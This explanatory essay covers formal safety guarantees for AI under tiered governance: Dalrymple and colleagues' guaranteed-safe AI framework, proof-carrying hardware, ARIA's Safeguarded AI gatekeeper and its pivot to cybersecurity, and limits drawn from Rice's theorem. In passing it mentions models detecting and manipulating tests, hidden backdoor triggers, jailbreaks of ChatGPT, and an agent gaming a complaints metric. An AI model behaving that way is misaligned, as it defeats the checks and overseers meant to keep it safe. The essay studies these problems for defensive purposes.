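# Formal Safety Assurances for Bounded AI Behaviour under Graduated Governance

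## What would a formal assurance guarantee, and what is graduated governance?

Formal assurance means backing a claim about a system's behaviour with a mathematical argument that other people can check, and stating the assumptions on which the argument rests. Engineers already do this for some aircraft controllers and medical software, and some researchers want to extend the practice to artificial intelligence. Graduated governance means setting rules in levels, so that a more capable, more independent or riskier system has to meet stricter requirements. Regulators and AI companies have begun to write such rules. The two should fit together, because rules in levels require evidence before a system can move up. A proof would be very strong evidence, though whether anyone can produce one depends on the exact claim.

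Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a system built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text) the job of refunding customers. At first the agent only proposes refunds, and an employee approves each one. Later the company lets it pay refunds itself, up to a total of $2,000 a day. Later still, the company also lets it start helper agents and share the work among them. The same model could run at all three stages, which differ in how much can happen before a person checks.

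### What testing leaves open

Testing the agent on many past requests, the obvious way to find out whether it is ready, can reveal errors but can never establish that there are none. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point about programs around 1970. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts, he allowed an exception for programs with finitely many possible inputs, because a tester can try them all, which amounts to a proof. A function of two yes-or-no answers needs only four tests. But a 200-character customer message in an alphabet of 100 symbols can take 10^400 forms, and a million tests would cover almost none of them.

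This problem is worse for language models, because success on one message is weak evidence of success on a slightly different one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI tested ChatGPT in detail for several months, and that users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. A malicious insider could even plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find for anyone who does not already know it. The system may also behave differently under test. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the AI developer Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own criteria for misaligned systems, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

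A proof covers every possible case at once, without trying each one. Suppose every payment passes through a small piece of ordinary software that keeps a running total T of the day's refunds. When a request arrives for a positive amount of x dollars, the software pays only if T + x is at most 2,000, and then adds x to T. At the start of the day T is 0. If T is at most 2,000 before a request, it is at most 2,000 afterwards, because the software either leaves T unchanged or raises it to T + x, which it has just checked against the limit. So T never exceeds 2,000, after any number of requests in any order. The proof does not depend on the language model's behaviour, so it holds whatever customers write and however the model responds.

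The proof does depend on other assumptions. Its conclusion no longer follows if a payment can reach the bank by another route, or if the software handles two requests at once and both read the old value of T. In 1977 Donald Knuth, another pioneer of the field, attached a warning to a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." The University of Washington (2014) has taught this line to programming students alongside Dijkstra's. The two lines complement each other, because testing can expose a false assumption behind a proof. A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to apply but that the proof does not itself establish.

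### Four strengths of claim

People use the word "guarantee" for claims with very different support. The strongest support is a proof that, under the stated assumptions, the failure does not happen in any case. The argument about the running total is a proof of this kind.

A sound bound allows for the possibility of failure but sets an upper limit on its probability, which holds if the assumptions do. Suppose a random number generator, out of the agent's reach, picks each refund for inspection with a probability of one in five, and the inspecting employee always recognises a wrong refund. Then the chance that 20 wrong refunds all escape is 0.8^20, or about 1.2 per cent, however cleverly the agent chooses them. This calculation does not require knowing how often the agent errs. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from safety engineering in which two redundant components each fail at a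 rate of at most 1/n. If they fail independently, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Without independence, that bound may not hold. Two fraud detectors that learned from the same data, for example, will tend to miss the same frauds, so the combined rate may be little better than 1/n.

A statistical confidence bound is calculated from samples. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in N trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, so N trials without a failure support the claim that p is below about 3/N at 95 per cent confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. If each mile is treated as an independent trial,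 the confidence in that claim is about 63 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound is about three failures in a million miles.

Unlike a sound bound, a confidence bound can be wrong even when every assumption holds, because an unlucky sample can contain no failures. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is wrong up to one time in twenty. It also depends on future conditions resembling those in the sample. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and the million miles would then no longer represent real road conditions. Similarly, the refund agent's record would no longer be representative if customers learned which stories win a refund.

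A heuristic estimate is a judgement by informed people, supported by reasons but not by a calculation that ties those reasons to a number. Much of the current evidence about the most advanced models takes this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing unintended goals across most situations, without anyone having noticed) is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It supports this with four lines of evidence that it grades individually as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", including experience with earlier models and a direct assessment of the current ones. The conclusion may well be right, but several moderate reasons add up to a strong one only if they do not share a flaw. Anthropic lists one possible shared flaw, that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

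Dalrymple and colleagues set out a finer scale for verification, with eleven levels from no quantitative guarantee, through several kinds of testing, to a sound bound at level 9 and a proof short enough for humans to read at level 10. They treat a formal proof as a sound bound of zero. The distinction is still useful, because a proof like the one about the running total needs no probabilities, while a bound like the one for inspections is only as good as the probabilities that go into it.

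### What makes behaviour bounded

The value of an assurance depends on what it claims as well as on how strongly the claim is supported, so a proof of something trivial can be worth less than a rough estimate of something important. "This agent can never pay out more than its daily cap" is a different claim from "this agent never causes harm", and the first can be proved largely because it limits the behaviour in three respects.

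The claim limits the actions to payments, each consisting of an amount and an account that software can inspect. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) bases its whole design on this idea, using typed contracts that declare the form of each action an agent may request. The claim also limits the setting to one payment system with one running total. If the agent can also edit orders or email customers, the cap doesn't restrict what it does there. Finally, the claim limits the time to one day, and over a year the same cap allows $730,000 in payments.

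Time matters even more when the assumptions are uncertain. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system proved safe over n steps, relative to a mathematical description of its surroundings. If that description is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps and 37 per cent over 10,000.

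The rule "never causes harm" has none of these limits. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts far outside the conversation, so a precise version of the rule would need a very detailed model of the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Harm is also a vague word, and reasonable people disagree about some cases. A measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system starts to optimise for it. An agent could then lower complaints by making it difficult to complain.

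A claim is easier to specify when it is about the whole system and not the AI component. For example, no one can write down exactly what a correct refund decision is, but the total paid out is easy to define. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar narrow targets, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a given place or for a given period.

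A narrow guarantee still permits many bad outcomes. The refund agent could send $2,000 to fraudsters every day and turn away every honest customer without breaking its cap. A reasonable test of whether a guarantee is worth having is therefore whether the people who would bear the worst outcome it permits could accept that outcome. A retailer may be able to accept losing $2,000 a day. A cap on the number of drug doses that a hospital system can order per day would probably fail the test, because a single wrong dose can do unacceptable harm.

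### Rules that come in levels

Under graduated governance, a system's level determines what evidence its developer must supply and how much freedom the system has. The term is descriptive and doesn't refer to a single scheme. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), on AI in software development, calls it a "governance gradient", and *Safe-SDL* (2026), on laboratories that run their own experiments, calls it "progressive autonomy". *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remotely operated undersea equipment, and to the levels of driving automation on which rules for cars are now based. Schemes differ in the quantity they use to set the level.

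Some schemes base their levels on AI capability. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. Anthropic's policy has similar capability thresholds. The company counts one of them as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In a November 2026 securities filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026), Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold based on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. A level can therefore take effect because of a forecast, which leaves little time to assemble a proof afterwards.

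The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by legal risk category. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page lists four categories: spam filters go unregulated, chatbots must meet transparency duties, recruitment systems face strict requirements, and social scoring is banned. (The strict requirements for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III start only on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.) *Risk levels*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, places customer service chatbots among the applications with minimal rules or none. Because the category depends on the use, the refund agent would probably stay there at all three of its stages.

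Autonomy is the remaining measure, and the one on which the refund agent's position visibly changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can require even a highly capable agent to ask before each step. The scale in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) fits the refund agent closely. Level 1 covers tool use under human confirmation, level 3 covers delegated authority over outside actions for extended periods, and level 4 covers systems that can start sub-agents.

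Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that fixed risk tiers and autonomy levels are increasingly insufficient on their own as AI systems turn from static tools into agents. The refund agent partly supports their argument, because a company could triple its exposure without changing the agent's model or legal category. This is a reason to carefully choose the measure used to grade systems, and perhaps to use several, but any measure still needs a rule for what evidence allows a system to move up a level.

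Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, asks of any task what level it deserves "and what verification makes that level defensible". For formal assurance, this means asking whether there is a guarantee worth having about the behaviour that a level permits, and whether anyone can give it before the system moves to that level. Track records are weak on the second question. *Safe-SDL* promotes a laboratory system after an incident-free history of, typically, hundreds of operations. By the 3/N rule, 300 clean operations support a failure rate below 1 per cent. For an agent that handles 100 refunds a day, that is compatible with one wrong refund daily. The record also comes from a period of closer supervision than the one it is meant to justify. *ARC* (2026), a scheme for robots, provides no route to approval for its top level of autonomy, on the ground that the available evidence cannot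 yet support one.

For the refund agent, the guarantee at the proposal stage would be that no money moves without an employee's approval. How useful that is depends on whether the employee reads what they approve. At the next stage, the guarantee would be that the agent's refunds stay within a daily cap of $2,000. Once the agent can start helpers, someone has to establish, before the first one runs, that the same cap applies to the combined refunds of the agent and its helpers.

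## How do guaranteed-safe AI proposals aim to produce a guarantee?

The proof about the refund agent's running total took only a few lines because everything it covered happened inside one small program. Most outcomes people care about happen outside the program, and proving anything about them requires a mathematical description of the outside world. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals that include such a description. Each combines an AI system with a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines precisely which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model.

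### Definition 3.1

Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024 to cover several research agendas that had developed separately. Under their Definition 3.1, such a system has a quantitative safety guarantee that these components produce together and that meets three criteria.

The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. Someone therefore has to decide, for example, that a 3 per cent chance of a fault is tolerable, and publish that figure so that outsiders can dispute it.

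The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof certificate (a record of a proof that a small, trusted program can check), a bound on the probability of failure, or a weaker guarantee, such as an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows.

The world model must cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, which means allowing for everything that could really happen plus some things that could not. For example, the proof about the refund cap covered requests of any size in any order. A guarantee that holds in such a model also holds in reality, where fewer things can happen. However, some safe systems will fail the check because of dangers that exist only in the model.

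The world model makes guarantees about outcomes possible. Without one, a verifier can check only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, such as "never approve a refund larger than the order". A rule against refusing a refund when that would leave the customer unable to pay the rent needs a model of customers, because the outcome depends on facts about them. The model needs only enough detail to express the specification and predict whether an action would break it.

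The guarantee holds if the verifier can establish that the AI's behaviour satisfies the specification, even if nobody understands how the AI works. The verifier can check the whole system before deployment, or each proposed action while the system runs. Older ideas about keeping a dangerous AI "in a box" restrict the channels through which it can act, for example by letting it answer only yes or no. With a verifier, the channel can be as wide as the task needs, because the verifier has to approve what goes through it.

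An appendix to the paper states the definition in symbols. A policy π describes the AI by giving the probability of each possible next action, based on everything it has observed and done. A world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, such as the chance of an accident. The verifier V computes or estimates that number and may return a range. The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) falls within a permissible set of values.

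The world model returns a set of distributions because sometimes nobody can justify choosing a single one. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and a verifier can deal with it.

### A controller with an uncertain failure rate

Suppose an AI controls the pumps of a water-treatment plant, and any hour in which the pressure leaves its safe range counts as a failure. Engineers know that the probability of failure in each hour lies between 0.001 and 0.002, whatever happened in the hours before. They have no grounds for preferring any value between those two. The specification allows at most a 3 per cent chance of a failure during a deployment.

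The chance of at least one failure in n hours is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the hourly probability of failure. This rises with p, so the worst case is p = 0.002 in every hour. Over 24 hours, the chance is about 2.4 per cent in the best case and about 4.7 per cent in the worst, so the verifier has to refuse certification, even though the controller may be safe enough. Over 12 hours, the worst case is about 2.4 per cent, so the verifier certifies the controller for that period. The longest run it could certify is 15 hours.

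Averaging the range to 0.0015 would give a risk of just under 3 per cent over 20 hours, so a 20-hour run would pass, although its true risk could be as high as 3.9 per cent. Averaging assumes that the higher values are no more likely than the lower ones, and the engineers have no evidence for that.

After 12 hours the certificate expires and the controller must be verified again. This renewal could easily be a formality. If the plant repeats the calculation with the same numbers, it will certify two consecutive runs at 2.4 per cent each, and the risk over the whole day will again be 4.7 per cent. A limit of 3 per cent per run is much weaker than a limit of 3 per cent per day, and the specification has to state which one society has accepted.

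Renewal is useful when it brings in new information. For example, the engineers may have replaced a worn valve, or readings from the last shift may have ruled out the upper part of the range. If the hourly probability is now at most 0.001, the probability over 24 hours is at most 2.4 per cent, so the controller can run for a full day.

### Deployment for a limited time

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of limited deployment for real systems. The operator sets a time horizon, and operations shut down or move to a safe mode unless the system passes verification again before the horizon ends. A shorter horizon also makes verification easier because there are fewer possible futures to check. The horizon is convenient to vary under graduated governance, since a regulator could allow the plant hours at first and days once the range is narrower.

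The time limit alone doesn't help if the world model becomes inaccurate during a run. The proof can't check its own assumptions, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it operates for signs that the model is wrong. At the plant, the model might predict that the pressure will stay within a certain band. Repeated readings outside the band would suggest that something has changed, perhaps because of a leak, and that the range of 0.001 to 0.002 is no longer supported.

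The operator also needs something safe to switch to, because turning off the controller of a moving car or stopping every pump in a city's water supply would be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the whole system to a safe state. In their example of a self-driving car, the main system follows a full "rulebook" of driving rules, ranked by priority, in the conditions it was designed for. The backup keeps to a smaller core of safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Monitors detect signs that the car is about to leave its intended conditions, so the backup can act before it does.

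A backup can also allow a longer run. Suppose the pump controller's monitor and backup together prevent at least four out of five failures, whatever their cause. The worst-case hourly probability of failure falls from 0.002 to 0.0004, and the worst case over 24 hours falls to about 1 per cent, well within the limit. But the guarantee now depends on the four-in-five figure, which needs evidence as good as that for the original range. If the monitor reads the same pressure sensor as the controller, a faulty sensor could defeat both.

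### Scales for the three components

Engineers can build each component in more or less demanding ways. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Each column has its own ranking, so a level 3 world model does not correspond to a level 3 specification.

| Level | World model (W) | Safety specification (S) | Verifier (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
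| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Judgements of a pool of people | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomly chosen details |
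| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Black-box fuzzing: an automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes in parts and humans audit | White-box fuzzing, which also uses the system's internal states |
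| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | A complete encoding of everything humans might want | The same eventual coverage, combined with white-box fuzzing |
| 8 | | | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
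| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that humans can read and check |

For world models, the highest levels of the scale are achievable in simple or controlled environments. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 4 or 5. They doubt that hand-written models can work for systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems. Those models would have to come at least partly from machine learning. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which human experts could read and audit. Alternatively, a learning system could infer a probability distribution over many candidate theories from data. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's authors, wants to use such a distribution to bound the probability of harm.

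People are especially hard to account for, because a model of human behaviour that was both accurate and easy to understand would be extremely hard to build. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the ways a person might behave, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe under every one of them. This works well when the list can include everything a person might do. If the task requires cooperation, the list has to leave some behaviour out. For example, no controller can keep a plant safe if its operators might do anything, including opening every valve by hand.

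The refund cap is a level 3 specification because it is a hand-written formal rule for one limited property. Higher levels are meant to capture more of what people mean by safety. Unlike the reward functions that developers often use to train AI, a specification must be possible to satisfy completely. An agent that maximises an unlimited reward always has a reason to push further, whereas a system that has met its specification has nothing more to gain.

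Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a formal definition of harm, based on causal models. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default is that customers get what they are owed. If the agent refuses a customer who is owed a $50 refund, the customer ends up below the default, and paying would have avoided this, so the refusal is harmful. If the customer is owed nothing, refusing leaves them at the default and does no harm. The definition is precise, but someone still has to make the difficult judgements about what the default should be and how to value the outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues present it only as a starting point.

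For verifiers, the decisive step is from level 7 to level 8. Suppose a system can face a million equally likely situations, and a verifier checks them without finding a failure. At level 7, the verifier would eventually check them all, but if engineers stop it early, they can't tell how many are left. At level 8, they could use a formula to show that, for example, at most 10,000 remain. Even if the system failed in all of these, its probability of failure would be at most 1 per cent. Verifiers below level 8 don't provide such a bound to compare with the specification, so Dalrymple and colleagues ask for level 8, 9 or 10 where people need strong guarantees.

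Guaranteed-safe AI proposals do not require a proof that humans can read. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is much easier, and a program of a few hundred lines can do it. People only have to trust that program. AI systems can therefore help produce guarantees about other AI systems without being trusted themselves, because a wrong proof would fail the check.

One system can combine several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers might model a system's sensors at level 5 and accept much less rigour for social phenomena. This is sensible, but if a guarantee depends on both parts, a high level in one does not compensate for a low level in the other. For example, the pump controller's 12-hour certificate is a sound bound, which is level 9 on the verifier scale. If the range of 0.001 to 0.002 came from a black-box simulator, which is a level 1 world model, the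 certificate deserves no more confidence than the simulator.

The paper's examples vary in the same way. In one, an AI translates a program from one programming language to another. The specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain types of security flaw, and the world model consists of the allowed inputs and the powers of a possible attacker. Existing methods can already do this for some simple programs. In another example, a medical agent's specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model describes the human body. That specification restates the aim in words, and most of the work would be turning it into mathematics.

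### Provably compliant systems

A year earlier, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, had set out a more radical version in *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). They assume that very capable AI will often be hostile or controlled by hostile people. Their approach relies on the fact that no intelligence can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.

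The main building block of these proposals is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. The idea comes from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Provably compliant hardware would check the proof and refuse to run code without a valid one. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that would extend this to physical actions by allowing only those that comply with a formal rule. A drone, for example, would take off only with a valid authorisation. "Meta-contracts" would control how people create and change these contracts, for instance by requiring a vote.

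Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the whole arrangement with a terrorist group that wants to use AI to help release a deadly virus. The biochemical design software would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans. Data-centre chips would not run uncertified AI programs, and chip factories would not sell chips without similar checks. DNA synthesisers would require a proof of safety before making the material, and drones would require one before flying. The attackers would have to get past all of these checks.

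Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal differs from the general framework in its treatment of neural networks. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would still discover useful algorithms, but AI tools would then rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its specification. Humans would keep control of the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group that includes both men, treat this replacement of neural networks as one option among several.

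The emphasis on hardware addresses a weakness in proofs about software. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines underneath. In a "Rowhammer" attack, for example, a program reads some memory cells so often that it changes the contents of neighbouring cells, which a proof about the software assumes cannot happen. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore start with simple components, such as sensors and memory devices, whose proofs are based on physics, and then combine these into larger systems. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given three months later, Tegmark (2023) sets the standard as harm being "impossible according to the laws of physics".

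Even a proof of that strength covers only what its specification states. Tegmark and Omohundro note that it is easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. They also recount that, for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". A lock with that code could have satisfied their login specification, since anyone who typed eight zeros would have had valid credentials.

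The plan also depends on nearly universal adoption. All providers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that it ran only code with a proof of compliance. The specifications would be "risk-commensurate", which makes this a form of graduated governance that chips would enforce automatically. Tegmark and Omohundro compare it with drug approval, where the burden of proof falls on the company that wants to sell the drug. However, a country can regulate drugs on its own, while powerful chips that run any code would undermine the plan wherever they were. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

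### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, hoped a demonstration would win people over. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 paper, designed its £59 million programme. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions in a particular application and keep the agent within agreed limits.

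The workflow had three AI components, all built from the most advanced available models. For an electricity grid, the first would help human experts write a mathematical model of the grid and quantitative specifications of safety and success. The second would search for proofs that the probability of unsafe behaviour stays below a limit when a neural network controls the grid, and put them into certificates that a formally verified program could check. The third would train a powerful general model into a network whose behaviour is easier to verify. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, Dalrymple therefore intended to have a neural network control the grid.

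Dalrymple divided the programme into technical areas, each meant to refute a common objection. The first area, for languages and tools, was to show that safety in the real world can be formally specified. The machine-learning area was to show that an AI with a provable specification could compete economically. Its target was a controller for an important complex system, tested in simulation, that had verified probability bounds and outperformed uncertified alternatives. The applications area was to show that people would use such a system, by getting an organisation to do so. In response to public feedback, Dalrymple relaxed the standard of proof for the machine-learning area from sound bounds to levels 7 to 9 of the verifier scale. The lower end of that range is below the standard in the paper he co-authored.

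The larger purpose was political. The thesis includes a simplified game in which the major players choose whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. Their choice depends on how long this would take and how much of the economic value of unconstrained AI they could still obtain. Dalrymple estimated that people expected 30 years of research and 3 per cent of the value, which would make cooperation undesirable. He hoped that after a successful programme they would expect 13 years and 6 per cent. The game would then become a "stag hunt", in which cooperating is rational for each player as long as the others cooperate too. These figures are assumptions of the model, but they explain why a demonstration on an electricity grid mattered so much to the plan. The demonstration would mainly change what governments and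 companies believed was possible.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of June 2026 lists 22 theory projects funded towards this plan. Together, these projects aim to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Nine more teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For the machine-learning area, ARIA planned to grant £18 million to one organisation and set a deadline of 1 October 2025.

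### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA never awarded the grant. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November 2025 interview with Dalrymple, explains why he came to expect that he would probably select no team. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by the evaluation group METR showed the same trend. He now thought that many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default". When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, he agreed.

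The programme's applications also changed. ARIA dropped its planned call for projects that control physical systems, which was meant to show a way of deploying AI that was much safer than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, as of November 2026, AI had advanced so fast that it had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A safer way of deploying AI does little to contain dangerous capabilities that people can already get through less safe services.

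Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, from May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools because AI was progressing faster. She adds that the programme would focus on making society more resilient because a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

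These reasons affect guaranteed-safe AI differently. Faster progress helps in one way, because better models can write more of the proofs and make the gatekeeper cheaper to build, but it also leaves less time to build it. The loss of hope for a consensus is more serious, since the original plan needed other countries and companies to adopt the workflow. Neither reason is evidence that the gatekeeper is technically impossible. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area before any team could try to train the verified controller, so this programme did not test the objection that such a controller could not compete economically.

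The new programme retains much of the older mathematics. Its tools would store programs, specifications and proofs in a shared database, which could accept a change only if it came with a valid proof. Many AI agents could then work in parallel without corrupting each other's results. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme's money goes to ways for people to examine these. Another part goes to the problem of giving regulators good reason to believe that a company's proof is about the system the company is actually running.

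Ammann also keeps the design of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. This design is now one of several possibilities for when the tools have matured. For now, the programme concentrates on cybersecurity.

### The turn to cybersecurity

Ordinary software is an attractive place to start because the world model is comparatively simple. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's call for proposals of 20 May 2026, argues that an attacker who can only send data to a computer succeeds by driving its software into a state that the designers did not intend, so a proof that the software stays in its intended states would rule out such attacks. The call excludes deception of employees, wrong configuration, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information from this claim. ARIA estimates that the remaining, purely digital attacks account for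 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

The main obstacle has been the labour that proofs require. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system core with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. ARIA expects AI to change this, and cites a 2025 benchmark that asked language models to write programs and prove that the programs met a given specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and on 27 per cent in Lean, a more general language for mathematical proofs. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so it did not test whether the models could work out what a program should do.

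The call offered £20 million for "blue teams", which build and verify important software, and a "red team", which attacks it. They work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attacks, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The red team can watch the whole development process, so secrecy does not protect a weak design. ARIA says it funds attacks on software that already has a proof because the specification may be incomplete, the description of the attacker may omit a real line of attack, or the trusted base may include an assumption that fails in practice.

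This turn also changed what was being guaranteed. The gatekeeper was supposed to guarantee what an AI system would do in the world, whereas most cybersecurity proofs guarantee the behaviour of software that AI has helped to write. The AI itself may be as unreliable as before. In terms of the scales, these proofs combine a strong verifier with a limited specification, and they have much less need for a model of people or physical processes. This problem is easier, but solving it is still useful. For example, such a proof could cover the software that enforces the refund agent's daily cap.

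Dalrymple and colleagues argued in 2024 that partial successes of this sort were plausible even if the most ambitious proposals failed. By November 2026, ARIA had funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million under its new direction, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call's timetable put the first attacks in mid-October, but ARIA's programme page does not yet report how any of the software performed. A further round of applications closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

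In the older applications work, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The team is now working with industrial partners on AI tools that would use the models to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

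## Can the AI model itself be proved safe?

Most of the proofs that ARIA now funds concern ordinary software. A proof about the model itself would be worth more, because it would hold wherever people used the model. Several theorems limit what can be proved about a model, but much less than some AI papers claim. The larger obstacles are the size of modern models and the lack of a precise statement to prove.

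### What Rice's theorem excludes

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result about the "halting problem" to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For any such property, no single method can take an arbitrary program, always finish, and always correctly determine whether the program has it.

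The proof turns the halting problem into a question about behaviour. For any program T, one can write a refund program that runs T and pays out a million dollars if T stops. This program overpays only if T stops, so a method that could tell whether any given refund program ever overpays could also tell whether any given T stops, which Turing showed no method can do for every T.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. The software that keeps a running total of refunds, for example, can be proved to stay under its daily cap. The theorem also allows a method that sometimes fails to reach an answer. A checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety will never approve an unsafe program, though it will reject some safe ones. A regulator can't have a scanner that correctly sorts every system into safe and unsafe, so the developer has to supply a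 system that comes with a proof, or one built so that a proof is easy to find.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. They imagine a program that runs an arbitrary program T and then executes a routine that harms people. Deciding whether this program does harm requires deciding whether T stops. No method can do that for every T, so no method can decide harm for every program. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing a superintelligence.

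Alfonseca and colleagues' mathematics is correct, but their conclusion depends on defining containment as a strategy that stops a program when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. The difficulty comes from having to let every harmless program through. A strategy that only had to block harmful programs could switch everything off or, less drastically, permit a short list of harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricted systems are no use here, because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change needs a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. That may be true, but their theorem doesn't support it, because computability theory can't show how useful an AI remains when its actions have to pass a check.

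### Systems that always stop

A more constructive response is to set aside arbitrary systems and build ones that can be verified. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI satisfies a "judge function", a program that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. They propose starting with a few components that provably satisfy the judge and combining them only in ways that preserve that property. This yields infinitely many systems that provably satisfy the judge.

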